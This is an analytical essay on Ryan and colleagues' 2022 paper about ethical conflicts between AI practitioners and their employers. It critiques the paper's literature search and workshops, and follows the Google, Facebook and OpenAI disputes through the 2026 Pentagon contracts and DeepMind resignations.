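# Value Conflicts Between Large Technology Companies and Their Employees: The 2022 Paper by Mark Ryan and Colleagues

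## The paper's question and its review of earlier research

*An AI ethics 'David and Goliath'* (2022) is an article by Mark Ryan, Eleni Christodoulou, Josephina Antoniou and Kalypso Iordanou in the journal *AI & Society*. It examines moral disagreement between people who work on artificial intelligence and their employers. By then, technology companies had made many public commitments to ethical AI. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) lists principles from Microsoft, Google and IBM and cites a 2019 count of 84 AI ethics guidelines worldwide. Disputes had also broken out inside some of the same companies. The article opens with two that reached the press, over Timnit Gebru's departure from Google and Frances Haugen's disclosure of internal Facebook documents.

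The four authors are Ryan, a philosopher at Wageningen Economic Research in the Netherlands; Christodoulou, who works in social and political science at the University of Cyprus; and Antoniou, a computer scientist, and Iordanou, a psychologist, both at UCLan Cyprus. Ryan argued in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, because trust in the full sense requires a party that can feel goodwill or answer for its actions.

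The research was part of SHERPA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of AI and big data. According to *Ethical Issues of AI*, a book chapter that draws on the same project, the aim was to go beyond literature reviews and find out what people mean when they speak of ethical issues in AI. SHERPA researchers ran ten case studies of organisations and a Delphi study, which surveys experts over several rounds. The paper's workshops also took place within SHERPA, and the paper's literature review includes the project's earlier results.

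Ryan and colleagues ask three questions. The first is what kinds of AI ethics scholars discuss at the level of the organisation, and how that compares with practice. The second is what values AI practitioners hold, according to the literature and their own sample. The third is what tensions both sources show between an organisation's ethics and its employees' values, and how to resolve or reduce them.

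Ryan and colleagues use "AI practitioner" to mean anyone who develops, designs, deploys, integrates, uses or assesses AI within an organisation. This broad definition includes a machine-learning engineer, an ethics researcher such as Gebru, and an insurance clerk who works with a fraud-detection tool. These people have very different means of obstructing a project they dislike.

The paper's central claim is that the business interests of AI organisations conflict with the morals of their employees, and that the employees are the weaker side. Ryan and colleagues attribute this weakness to fear of losing one's job, unequal power within the hierarchy, and the risk that a reputation as a troublemaker will follow someone throughout their career. They do not consider such conflict inevitable. They cite business ethics research on how ethical conduct can benefit a company, and they acknowledge that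 a manager may see a product's wider context when a developer does not.

Ryan and his colleagues gathered their own data for only one part of the paper, which uses transcripts of three workshops with 19 practitioners in June and July 2021. The literature review reports other people's findings, along with some of Ryan's and Antoniou's earlier ones. The Google and Facebook disputes fit the paper's title best, but the authors did not study them first-hand and relied almost entirely on journalism in outlets such as *Wired*, *The Washington Post* and *The Guardian*.

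### The literature search

In August 2021 Ryan and colleagues searched Scopus, a large database of academic abstracts. They looked for publications whose titles, abstracts or keywords included a technology term (artificial intelligence, AI, machine-learning), a moral term (ethics, ethical, moral, societal) and an organisational term (organisation, business, company and their variants). The search returned over 700 results. They kept only publications in English (692), then only articles, books, chapters and conference proceedings (574), then only those from the previous ten years (520). Removing disciplines such as physics and environmental science left 441.

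The last round of screening removed 96 per cent of the publications that had passed the earlier filters, by far the largest share of any round. Going by abstracts and keywords, Ryan and colleagues kept only publications that explicitly addressed AI, dealt with its ethical impacts, and focused on organisations or practitioners implementing it. Seventeen remained. The paper does not report how many people made these judgements or whether they agreed. The researchers sorted the contents of the 17 by hand under three headings that match their research questions. They describe the result as a snapshot and admit that some of the 17, when read in full, contained very little of relevance.

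### What the 17 publications contain

Ryan and colleagues report that most of the articles imply that organisations take up ethics either for money or because the law requires it. Their illustrations come mainly from interviews by Ryan, Antoniou and colleagues (2021), in *Research and Practice of AI Ethics*. One interviewee attributed a focus on human rights to a condition of Austrian government funding. Another predicted that whoever pays will resist any guideline that makes no economic sense. Two remarks are limited evidence, and the review doesn't give the number of articles behind "most". Several other authors in the sample hold governments responsible for AI's harms and portray companies as reacting to policy.

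Most of the review's material on employees comes from Orr and Davis (2020), *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*. The two sociologists interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, seven each from private companies, the public sector and academia, for 48 minutes on average. They asked about each person's projects and how fairness and ethics entered into the design. They deliberately left "ethics" undefined because they wanted to learn what the interviewees took it to mean.

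These practitioners considered the law first. One from the public sector said that an organisation first asks whether a use of data is legal, while ethics is so nebulous that it is "nice to think about". Ryan and colleagues render this as a "nice to have", which is a little harsher. A private-sector interviewee saw an advantage in putting the law first, because a chief executive who is following a regulation does not have to defend a moral position to shareholders. Interviewees also relied on their employers' norms, but knew less about them than their confidence suggested. One who called the company "highly, highly ethical" could not remember what the letters of its motto stood for. Clients made the final decision on much of the rest, and Orr and Davis count senior executives and research funders as clients too.

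Orr and Davis found two imbalances in these accounts. The people who commission AI have the power to set its goals but often do not understand the technology, while those who build it understand the technology but work towards goals others chose. One interviewee said there is always someone "telling you what to do, not how to do it". Practitioners accepted responsibility for the technical choices and attributed the rest to lawmakers, employers, clients, users and even the machines.

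Ryan and colleagues describe Orr and Davis's study as the only one of the 17 that exclusively examined conflict between organisations and the values of practitioners. This overstates how well the study fits that description, because Orr and Davis set out to learn how practitioners distribute responsibility. They do report conflict where some interviewees felt that clients constrained their moral autonomy, but even these people deferred to the client while criticising the result. Nobody in the published findings refuses a task, organises a protest or resigns. The only protest in the article is a 2018 letter from 3,000 Google employees objecting to the company's AI work for the Pentagon. Orr and Davis take this example from the news and call it an anomaly.

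The other substantial interview study in the review has a different drawback, which is that most of the organisations it covered used AI in some other line of work. They included a Dutch municipality, a German agribusiness, health insurers and an energy company. *Organisational responses to the ethical issues of artificial intelligence*, by Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2021), draws on interviews with 42 people for the ten SHERPA case studies, held between June and December 2018. Each case included at least one person with technical expertise and one with managerial expertise. The interviewees knew the debate about AI ethics and described measures ranging from encryption and anonymised data to review boards and codes of conduct. But private companies said little about corporate social responsibility, and hardly anyone spoke of privacy as a human right.

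Stahl and colleagues concede that the organisations and people who agreed to talk may have been those already interested in ethics. For the study of value conflicts, a bigger limitation is that they investigated how organisations respond to ethical issues, so interviewees mostly described what their employer was doing about them. Someone who thought the employer was behaving badly had less occasion to say so, and perhaps less desire to, since a manager from the same organisation was also on the interview list. Positive accounts from such a study are therefore weak evidence that conflict was absent.

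In their review, Ryan and colleagues also describe a dilemma for the companies, which they call a Catch-22. A company that writes its own guidelines may be accused of trying to avoid stricter regulation. If it takes part in policy-making, critics see a powerful firm trying to control the rules. If it waits for the rules and then follows them, it appears to behave ethically only when forced to. Ryan and colleagues set this problem aside because, they say, it concerns organisations more than their conflicts with employees.

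This bind is less severe than it looks, because much of the complaint against voluntary guidelines is that they have no consequences. Green observes that company ethics boards lack the authority to veto projects, and treats the result as ethics-washing, a display of concern for ethics that defuses criticism and wards off regulation while the company does business as before. A company whose board could stop a product could answer that complaint, though critics might still suspect its motives. This matters to employees too, because an objection that cites the company's own principles will get only as far as the company is obliged to follow them.

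### What the search missed

The query contains no word for employee, worker, dissent or whistle-blowing, although the paper's third question is about employees in conflict with their organisations. None of the 17 titles contains such a word either, and several concern AI adoption, business strategy or consumer markets. The omission may have mattered little for articles about protests at particular firms, since their abstracts would probably mention a "company". Other omissions look worse. The query includes "business" and "company" but not "industry", "firm" or "corporate", and "ethics" and "moral" but not "fairness" or "accountability". The printed version also has no brackets, so its results depend on the order in which Scopus combines AND with OR. If Scopus applies OR first, every result had to contain the word "artificial", which would have excluded papers that mentioned only machine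 learning.

Because of these gaps, the search missed two studies that Ryan and colleagues could have found in the reference list of Orr and Davis, the study they relied on most. Holstein and colleagues (2019) examined what private-sector practitioners need in order to make machine-learning systems fairer. Veale and colleagues (2018) asked public-sector practitioners what they understood by fairness and what made it hard to achieve. Neither title contains any of the query's moral terms. A third omission, *This is Just a Prototype* (2020), is a set of case studies of software projects whose developers could speculate about the social harms of their systems but had no means of addressing them.

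These studies deal more with practitioners' needs and difficulties than with open conflict. Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf come much closer to that subject. They interviewed "ethics owners", the people responsible for ethics practices at a large number of Silicon Valley companies. In their 2019 Harvard Business Review article, *The Ethical Dilemma at the Heart of Big Tech Companies*, they described how the demand for predictable, profitable results puts more pressure on these employees to fit in and makes them less able to object to questionable products, and how a moral victory can look like a punishment while such products can earn big bonuses.

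Moss and Metcalf gave part of their explanation at a seminar recorded in Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020). They argued that faith in markets pushes ethics owners towards practices that don't affect the company's profits. Faith in meritocracy can turn ethics into a matter of individual decision, which takes the blame off the institution. In effect, this explains how a company can prevail over its employees without firing anyone, and it was in print well before the 2021 workshops. Moss and Metcalf had also published the research with danah boyd in the academic journal *Social Research*. A search for work on AI may have missed it because it belongs to a literature on "tech ethics" in general.

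Green reviewed that wider literature in an article published just after the August search and some months before *AI & Society* accepted Ryan and colleagues' paper in March 2022. Green wrote that individual engineers typically have little power to change corporate strategy, and that those who protest often resign or are replaced while the strategy stays the same. Green drew this from earlier books and reporting, which a search using different terms could have found.

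The reviewed items are also not all independent of the paper or of one another. Ryan co-wrote three of the 17, and Antoniou two of those three. Citing one's own relevant work is normal, but Stahl and colleagues and *Research and Practice of AI Ethics* report on the same ten case studies, so the review uses one set of interviews twice. Counting that set once, all the interviews come from two groups, 21 people in Australia and 42 in Europe. Neither research team had set out to study large technology companies.

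All this weakens the claim that the subject was little studied. Ryan and colleagues treat the shortage of relevant articles as an illustration of how little scholars had discussed it, but their search left out much of the subject's vocabulary and so cannot show that. A narrower claim is easier to defend. Interview research on rank-and-file AI developers in open conflict with an employer does seem to have been rare in 2021, and Orr and Davis had independently remarked that practitioners had received "surprisingly scant attention". No study asked explicitly what ethical concerns software engineers have, and what they feel they can do about them, until *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023).

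## What practitioners said in workshops, interviews and surveys

Ryan and colleagues analysed three workshops, each held in English on Microsoft Teams for three hours with two or three facilitators. The 19 participants, 15 men and 4 women, were personal contacts of SHERPA's partners. Seven worked on AI in cybersecurity and five on AI in media. The others were two AI developers, two teachers of AI design, two specialists in information security or network management, and one person in healthcare.

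The researchers also used the workshops for a second study, on whether dialogue and reflection change how people reason about AI design. That may be why they chose group discussion, although private interviews would have been a more natural way to ask about trouble with an employer.

Facilitators opened with an overview of the values that SHERPA had already identified. In breakout rooms, pairs of participants then described their most important professional value and a time they had acted on it at work. Participants next considered a fictional case in which developers disagree over a new social network. One group wants it to be free and funded by advertising, with AI that follows social media trends and finds the best audience for each product. The other wants to charge users a registration fee and use AI only for features that users choose, such as photo filters based on face recognition.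 Participants had an hour in small groups to work out what the design should achieve, with nine prepared questions to prompt them.

The study used thematic analysis, in which the analyst labels passages with codes and groups the codes into themes. One researcher coded the transcripts in NVivo, a program for sorting qualitative data, and discussed the codes with the other three. Ryan and colleagues say they used a single coder because time was short and they wanted consistency. One person is probably fairly consistent, but readers cannot tell whether a second coder would have sorted the same remarks differently.

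The coder began with ten themes, including empathy, creativity, responsibility, transparency and technical robustness. Conflict with an employer was not one of them. The researchers then sorted the themes under the same three headings as their literature review. They write that the match with the literature "became clear on analysis", but the headings came from their own research questions, so we can learn little from the match.

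### What the participants valued

Most participants started from technical robustness, meaning that a product works reliably and suits its purpose. Some called this the right thing to do, or good for the public. More stressed the success of the project or the need to avoid fines. One said a product designed without attention to robustness "could completely fail". The same person said the importance of transparency was "very dependent on who the client is". Another participant wanted companies to tell customers quickly about a data breach, citing the damage to the company.

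Most participants thought that technology companies had some duty to protect vulnerable users. Participant 4, in the first workshop, firmly disagreed, arguing that such a duty was too vague and would stop companies from doing their work. Participant 4 thought questions of responsibility should be left to the state and, in some cases, to spiritual authorities.

Participants in the same workshop also argued about how much choice users want. Participant 5 considered human agency the most important value and wanted people to decide for themselves which data to give a company. Participant 2 replied that the public often "want other people to look after them", and that governments and developers should take care of privacy and fairness.

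Several participants also described pressure to work fast. Participant 3 in the second workshop called this a huge problem, especially for junior developers, who face "pressure from the business to do things fast in a bad way". This participant accepted that companies need to be efficient, but said developers have to do some things well, such as privacy protection and authentication, because mistakes there can harm people.

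### The two resignations

Two participants had left jobs over a value conflict. Participant 4 was early in their career, liked the work and got on well with colleagues. But the participant said the company sold poor products to people who did not understand what they were buying, building a business "on top of the ignorance of our customers". It also cut corners and pushed the participant to rush products through. Participant 4 left, wanting to make something useful to society, and later found more motivation at a cybersecurity firm, where "we kind of fight the bad guys".

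This person also denied that companies must protect vulnerable users. Ryan and colleagues do not comment on this, but the two positions are compatible, because someone who wants adults to make their own choices has good reason to object when a seller relies on customers not knowing what they are choosing.

Participant 5's employer was using data from flawed research. Participant 5 could not in good conscience stand behind the research and told the employer that it was "not a robust piece of research". An "ongoing tussle" followed for about six months, and Participant 5 kept suggesting improvements, but none of them worked. The practice was "too embedded in their culture", and Participant 5 left.

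Participants 4 and 5 both thought the conflicts were avoidable. Ryan and colleagues conclude that both felt too small to bring about structural change. Participant 5's account supports this well. Participant 4's supports it less, because the article describes no specific objection that this person raised before leaving. The article also omits what either company made, how large it was, and what happened there afterwards.

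### How far the workshops support the paper

Ryan and colleagues introduce their discussion by saying that practitioners often feel vulnerable when working for large tech companies, and that the workshops reflected this. Yet their table of participants gives only a field of work and a nationality for each person. It names no employers, so it does not show that anyone had worked for a large technology company. Readers can't match the quotations to the table either, because the article numbers speakers afresh in each workshop. (The table also lists a P14 twice and has no P04.)

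The fictional case was poorly suited to studying value conflicts between employees and employers. The conflict is between two groups of developers, apparently of equal standing, with no manager giving orders and nobody's job at risk. The nine questions cover topics such as who should decide about advertising, who is responsible for a data leak, and how the platform affects human rights and the environment, but not whether participants had ever disagreed with their own employer. The exercise in pairs did give participants a chance to discuss such disagreements. Two people described resignations without being asked directly, which suggests that direct questions might have produced more accounts.

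Some of the article's summaries go beyond its evidence. Ryan and colleagues write that most participants disliked the pressure for speed, but both quotations about speed in the article come from the same person. Their published codebook has a code for companies pressing people to work fast even if it causes harm, and it lists two passages under that code, both in one file. Each file seems to be the transcript of one workshop, since no code appears in more than three files. The codebook can't be a complete count, because Participant 4's complaint about rushed work came from a different workshop and must be under another code, but two passages are too few to show that most participants shared this view.

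Ryan and colleagues also write in their discussion that many participants said their organisations cared only about what is legal. In the findings, however, they attribute that opinion to one person, who was criticising "five, or six big companies in California". Other participants stressed legal compliance, as Orr and Davis's interviewees had, but that doesn't mean they thought their employers cared about nothing else.

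The number of participants is a smaller problem than the questions. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies from 2019 to August 2025. The 26 that used workshops had an average of 12 participants, so 19 is respectable by comparison. A group that size can reveal a range of opinions and the reasons behind them, but not how common any opinion is. Participants who came through the contacts of an ethics project may care more about ethics than their colleagues do, and people who are being recorded in front of others may not share their worst stories.

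The resignations are still useful evidence, because even one case can count against a general belief. Participant 5 recognised a problem, explained it to the employer and spent half a year proposing improvements. So seeing what is wrong and arguing the case patiently is not always enough. This fits badly with the paper's conclusion that practitioners were often unsure how to put ethics into practice, and that training would make them more willing and able to do so. The findings include no example of a participant who was unsure about this. Ryan and colleagues also mention fear of dismissal and unequal power, but they do not say how much each obstacle matters.

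### Whether engineers lack knowledge or power

Unlike the workshops, an online survey by Widder and colleagues asked people to describe ethical concerns about software they had been asked to work on, what they did about them, and what happened as a result. The survey was open from May to August 2022 and drew 115 responses. Of the respondents, 21 also gave interviews, averaging 41 minutes. Respondents had an average of 17 years' coding experience and were recruited through Twitter, message boards, the blog of the programming site Stack Overflow and a developer meetup. Because they selected themselves, the researchers make no claims about how common any concern is.

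Military uses were the most common concern, raised by 17 respondents, followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Widder and colleagues sorted concerns by how much of the employer's business they called into question, from bugs, through intended features and whole products, to the organisation's reason for existing. Wider concerns were harder to resolve.

One engineer noticed a problem in simulations of construction cranes, and the company promptly investigated and found a data entry error. The same engineer had much less success when he objected to software that rounded the coordinates of houses and would have wrongly denied some owners insurance. He suggested a third answer, "maybe", for properties near a boundary. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. Another interviewee worked on fraud prevention at a payday lender and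 objected to payday lending itself. He saw no point in speaking up, since he would have been asking the founders to close the company.

This helps explain what participants said in the workshops. Technical robustness is an easy value to hold at work because employers usually want it too, and one of Widder and colleagues' interviewees even called software quality "the core of ethics". Participant 4 objected to how the company made its money, which left little to negotiate. Participant 5's case fits this explanation less well. Flawed research seems like a fault any employer would want to correct, but Participant 5's employer resisted for months.

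Widder and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is a lack of power, and that helping engineers spot ethical issues does little good if they cannot get those issues fixed. Several interviewees had already found a solution. One worked on an app that tracked workers' locations on their personal phones, and wanted to switch the tracking off whenever they left the site. His manager agreed that the company could not monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the change as too much work.

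A survey that recruits people with ethical concerns, however, will include few who failed to notice a problem. It can show that knowledge is not enough, but it can't tell us whether ignorance is rare. Deng and colleagues' review covers both kinds of people. More than 120 of its 161 studies report that practitioners lack knowledge or training, and more than 120 report that companies give this work low priority, so at least 80 must report both obstacles. Much of the missing knowledge is technical. Some practitioners, for example, ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what the measures meant. Training could help with that, but it would not have helped the engineer whose client didn't care.

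The interviews also show what gives an employee power. Savings help, and one person felt able to leave because of a life insurance payment after his father's death. Immigration status matters too. One interviewee explained that Indian engineers on H-1B work visas may have to leave the United States if they do not find another job quickly. Employees also have more power when the employer needs them badly. One engineer refused to release a rushed update to hospital software and told his manager to discipline or fire him, and management reconsidered. Another turned down a contract on ethical grounds, and the company hired someone else.

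Like the workshops, this study contains little about the largest companies. Only one interviewee worked for a Big Tech firm at the time, and he discussed no concerns about it. Ali, Christin and colleagues came closer in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), for which they interviewed 25 people doing ethics work in technology companies and observed industry workshops and training. These workers' colleagues mostly welcomed their goals, but the workers still met resistance when they tried to put those goals into practice. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) describes much the same pattern at the level of whole organisations. All four organisations it compares had ethics initiatives and public commitments, but their ethics structures lacked the authority to change major decisions when the pressure to deploy was high.

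### A less gloomy survey

People who answer a call for stories about ethical concerns are likely to have bad experiences to report. For *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) reached a wider group through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They surveyed 217 software practitioners from more than 100 companies in August 2024 and January 2025. The survey covered software in general, and 123 respondents (57 per cent) said their employer's software raised ethical issues.

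Seventy-five of those 123 (61 per cent) felt that their employer valued their opinions on the subject. About a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene when they noticed a problem. Of the 116 who answered a question about influence, 31 said that sharing their views with senior colleagues rarely or never affected the product. In the whole sample, 68 of 181 had been asked to work on software they considered unethical.

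The 61 per cent figure depends heavily on who took part. About a third of the respondents lived in Africa. People from the Global South, women and Black respondents were more likely to feel valued, but the two largest groups in the sample were white men from the Global North and Black women from the Global South, so it is hard to separate the effects of sex, race and country. A sample from Europe and the United States would probably have given a lower figure.

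Workshop participants complained about speed, but when the survey asked what came first when teams developed new features, 57 per cent of respondents chose quality standards and only 12 per cent chose deadlines. The quality option included safety and accessibility, so choosing it reflected well on respondents, and a team that puts quality first may still be in a hurry. Where deadlines did come first, 14 of 22 respondents said that this interfered with ethics. Pressure for speed may therefore be less widespread than Ryan and colleagues suggest, but still do harm where it is strong.

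Olson and colleagues found that many practitioners could not intervene, and recommended education and training to help them argue their case better. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees did persuade his team to leave facial recognition out of a project, by pointing out that the team was too small to add it. He succeeded because his employer had its own reasons to prefer an easier project. An employee whose concern threatens profits will seldom have that advantage.

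### Those who organised

Both workshop participants who resigned acted alone, whereas Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Tech Labor*, studied people who tried to act together. They interviewed 44 American labour organisers from 28 workplaces, for about 90 minutes each. The group included customer support staff, warehouse and gig workers, and union employees, as well as engineers and product managers. All had chosen to organise, and three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns, so the study is weak evidence of what most technology workers want.

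Pay, layoffs and job security were the most common priorities. Many interviewees also wanted a say in what their companies built, and gave climate change, policing and military work as reasons. One worker who labelled data for AI systems later suspected that the labels had helped to train weapons. "Nobody asked me if it was okay", the worker said. This value conflict differs from those in the workshops because the worker learned of the possible use only after doing the work and could not take the data back.

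Interviewees in the studies by Sum and colleagues and by Widder and colleagues agreed that power was the problem. Those in Sum and colleagues' study also described how employers defended their power. One company shut down its internal messaging system for several weeks after learning of union activity. Layoffs frightened people who might have joined, and workers on H-1B visas had to be careful about showing support. Some organisers received back pay after unfair dismissals, but one said the penalty was tiny compared with the company's income. Acting together gave these workers more influence than they had alone, and some campaigns won better pay and job protection, but it also exposed them to retaliation.

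They were also sceptical about resignation. One organiser often heard colleagues say they would not join because they were already looking for another job, and wanted to ask where they thought they would go. The answer depends on the job market. An engineer in Widder and colleagues' study recalled that after the 2008 financial crash, every developer he knew who lost a job had a new one within a week or two, but some of Sum and colleagues' interviewees had been out of work for well over a year.

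## Public disputes at Google, Facebook and OpenAI

Two of the press cases that Ryan and colleagues use involved protest letters at Google. The successful letter concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018, journalists revealed Google's part in the programme, which Green notes gave the company a chance at billions of dollars in later defence contracts. About 3,000 employees signed the letter, telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should stay out of the business of war.

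According to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Google's management at first resisted the employees' protest, several employees resigned, and Google eventually decided not to renew its contract with the Pentagon. Ryan and colleagues write that Google "halted" the contract, which is slightly too strong, because a company that declines to renew a contract can still finish the work it has agreed to do. The protest also led Google to publish a set of AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

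Ryan and colleagues point out that Google broke no law by working on Maven. Its employees objected anyway, unlike the practitioners in Orr and Davis's study, who looked to the law first.

### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Gebru and Mitchell founded and led Google's AI ethics team, and their job included studying the harms of technologies that Google was using. In 2020 Gebru co-wrote a paper on large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots. The paper warned that training them was expensive and bad for the environment, and that they could pick up racist, sexist and other abusive language from their data.

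Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take her name off it. Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI work, said it "didn't meet our bar for publication". Gebru called this explanation a smokescreen for stifling criticism. Google maintains that it accepted her resignation and did not fire her. Ryan and colleagues report this in a footnote, but they call her departure a "dismissal" in their abstract and a "firing" in their introduction. They say Google fired Mitchell too, but they don't report Google's reasons.

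About 3,000 Google employees and 4,000 academics, engineers and others signed a letter condemning the company's behaviour towards Gebru, but Google did not change its position.

### Frances Haugen

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager on its civic integrity team, which studied election interference. She quit in May 2021, saying the company did too little about harmful content, and leaked thousands of internal documents. She alleged that Facebook knew a safer algorithm would make people spend less time on the site and click on fewer advertisements, and that the company put profit first.

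Mark Zuckerberg denied the allegations. Ryan and colleagues describe the allegations in detail but mention his denial in half a sentence, only as an example of what a whistle-blower can expect from a former employer. They do not explain what he said in Facebook's defence.

Haugen took her complaint outside the company, so her case does not show whether petitions work. It illustrates a different kind of influence, in which an employee gives outsiders internal documents to check instead of signing a petition to show management that she disapproves. Ryan and colleagues do not say whether Facebook changed anything as a result, and so leave open whether she succeeded.

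### Two letters with opposite results

About 3,000 employees signed each of the Google letters, but only the first led the company to change course. Ryan and colleagues conclude that practitioners often have no clear-cut way to bring about change. They ask whether Pichai would have given in if the Maven letter had received no media attention, or if only 50 or 100 people had signed it. They answer that change often requires "a degree of public shaming or controversy".

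The first conclusion is reasonable, since a method that works once and fails once isn't dependable. The point about publicity is much weaker. The Gebru dispute was also widely covered in the press, and Ryan and colleagues call it "much-publicised". If both letters had publicity, it cannot explain why only one worked.

Another problem is that Ryan and colleagues know about these disputes because journalists reported them, so they could only have found public successes. If a company quietly drops a project after ten engineers complain, newspapers probably won't hear of it. The engineer who held back the hospital update in Widder and colleagues' study also succeeded privately. Publicity may still be necessary to change a large company's strategy, but a few famous disputes aren't enough to show that.

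The two letters also made different demands. The Maven letter asked Google to give up a project, while the Gebru letter condemned something Google had already done, and satisfying its signatories would have required management to admit that it had treated Gebru badly. If only money mattered, we might expect the opposite results, because leaving Maven put billions of dollars of future business at risk and an apology would have cost very little. This does not fit easily with the paper's claim that these conflicts set business interests against morals. Managers may also care about their authority over staff, even when little money is at stake. On the other hand, language models were already important to Google's products, so managers may have thought that letting the company's own researchers criticise them in print would lose more money than an apology would.

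Green explains successful protests differently, crediting the most notable improvements in technology to collective action among workers, activists, journalists and scholars. Maven fits this explanation well, since journalists exposed the project and employees then organised against it. The Gebru letter fits less well because it failed despite having thousands of supporters outside Google, including academics.

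The timing of public protest might matter more. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a cycle in which executives support an ethics or safety team until commercial incentives take over and the team slowly loses its funding. Some members then speak out, and the company breaks up the team. The newsletter places Haugen and Gebru in this cycle. If this is right, employees like them go public after losing the argument inside the company, which would make public protest look less effective than it is. But this is also a generalisation from well-known cases.

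### Google and the Pentagon in 2026

The pledge that employees won from Google after Maven lasted about seven years. Nolan reports that in February 2025 the company revised its AI principles and removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public website.

In April 2026 Google was negotiating to let the Pentagon use Gemini, its main AI model, on classified networks. More than 600 employees signed a letter to Pichai opposing the deal, as AFP reported in *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). More than 20 of them were directors, senior directors or vice presidents. The Maven protest inspired the organisers, who wanted Google to refuse all classified work for the time being. They argued that nobody at Google could tell whether the military was using the technology on a classified network to profile people or target civilians.

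The organisers said Google had proposed contract terms against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. They thought such terms would be unenforceable because Pentagon policy does not let outsiders impose controls on the Pentagon's AI systems. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses.

Bloomberg published *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) shortly after noon Washington time on Monday 27 April. Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg for *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The letter had been public for a few hours at most, so the case is a poor test of what publicity can do before a company commits itself. However, Google still had the contract in October, after months of criticism.

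The agreement allows use for "any lawful purpose". On mass surveillance within the United States, and on autonomous weapons that humans do not adequately oversee, it states only that the technology "is not intended for" such uses and "should not be used for" them. Experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon, much as the letter's organisers had predicted. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, added that Google must remove technical safeguards if they block a lawful use the government wants.

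The word "lawful" also covers more than it might seem to. Legal experts Nolan consulted said that current US law lets agencies buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice could amount to mass surveillance of Americans. The employees were again objecting to lawful conduct.

Google defended the relationship in a memo to staff, writing that it "proudly" works with the US military and plans to continue. The letter had collected about a thousand signatures by early May, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously. That was a third of the number who signed in 2018.

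### Why employees had less influence

Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, thinks layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry have left employees with less bargaining power. She thinks companies want to put the money into AI and believe it may even replace engineers. She also said that Google learned from Maven to restrict internal communication, and closed its internal social network and many of its mailing lists. The anonymous DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the deal, and that some did not know about the letter either.

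Layoffs and closed mailing lists may explain why fewer people signed, but the behaviour of other companies probably better explains why management disregarded those who did. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The Pentagon's response to Anthropic gave Google's managers a reason to accept the terms even if 3,000 employees had objected again.

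Google's plans had also changed. According to AFP, the company had worked for years to rebuild its military business, in competition with Amazon and Microsoft, so the employees in 2026 were asking management to give up part of its strategy. All these explanations are plausible, but several come from people who opposed the deal, and a single case cannot show how much each one mattered.

OpenAI also had a Pentagon contract that year. Employees dissented, at least one senior employee resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Bullock thought that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, seemed to guarantee against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of the contract, and that other clauses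 might undermine the guarantee.

This gives some support to Ryan and colleagues' idea about publicity. Google's deal attracted less attention than OpenAI's, and Google appears to have conceded less. But OpenAI was also losing customers, and Nolan reports no boycott of Google. Publicity may work mainly by reaching people who can cost a company money. Even then, it led OpenAI to promise better terms but not to give up the contract.

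### Resignations from DeepMind

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent the deal. *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, which Turner published in July 2026, describes how he took the matter to Jeff Dean, the executive who had defended Google's decision on Gebru's paper. Dean was by then sympathetic enough to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner also drafted limits for government AI contracts and had experts in military and surveillance law review them. By his account, senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, and nobody at the company evaluated his proposal.

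Turner says he resigned because DeepMind had broken its founding promise by selling AI to the military without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass spying. He reports that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, insisted after the deal that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". That claim is hard to reconcile with Google's revision of the principles in February 2025, unless Hassabis meant that they had not changed since then.

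Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that her doubts began with Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military. She stopped working the day after Google announced its Pentagon contract, using sick leave and holiday. In her resignation letter, she told colleagues that she no longer believed their technology would benefit society overall.

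Liguori had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently through power grids. Her case shows how the conflict has changed since Maven. An engineer in 2018 could refuse to work on software for analysing drone footage, but Gemini is a general-purpose model, so anyone who improves it may be improving a military tool. The anonymous DeepMind researcher had the same worry about "the things I've pushed to improve". Moving to another team might have satisfied someone who objected to Maven, but it does not solve this problem.

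Like the two workshop participants who quit, Turner and Liguori gave up on changing their employer from within. Other people left DeepMind in 2026 for reasons unrelated to the military. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cites reports that many researchers were frustrated by a shortage of Google's own AI chips, some of which the company was selling to competitors. The number of departures is therefore a poor measure of how many people objected to the Pentagon deal.

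### Three dismissals at OpenAI

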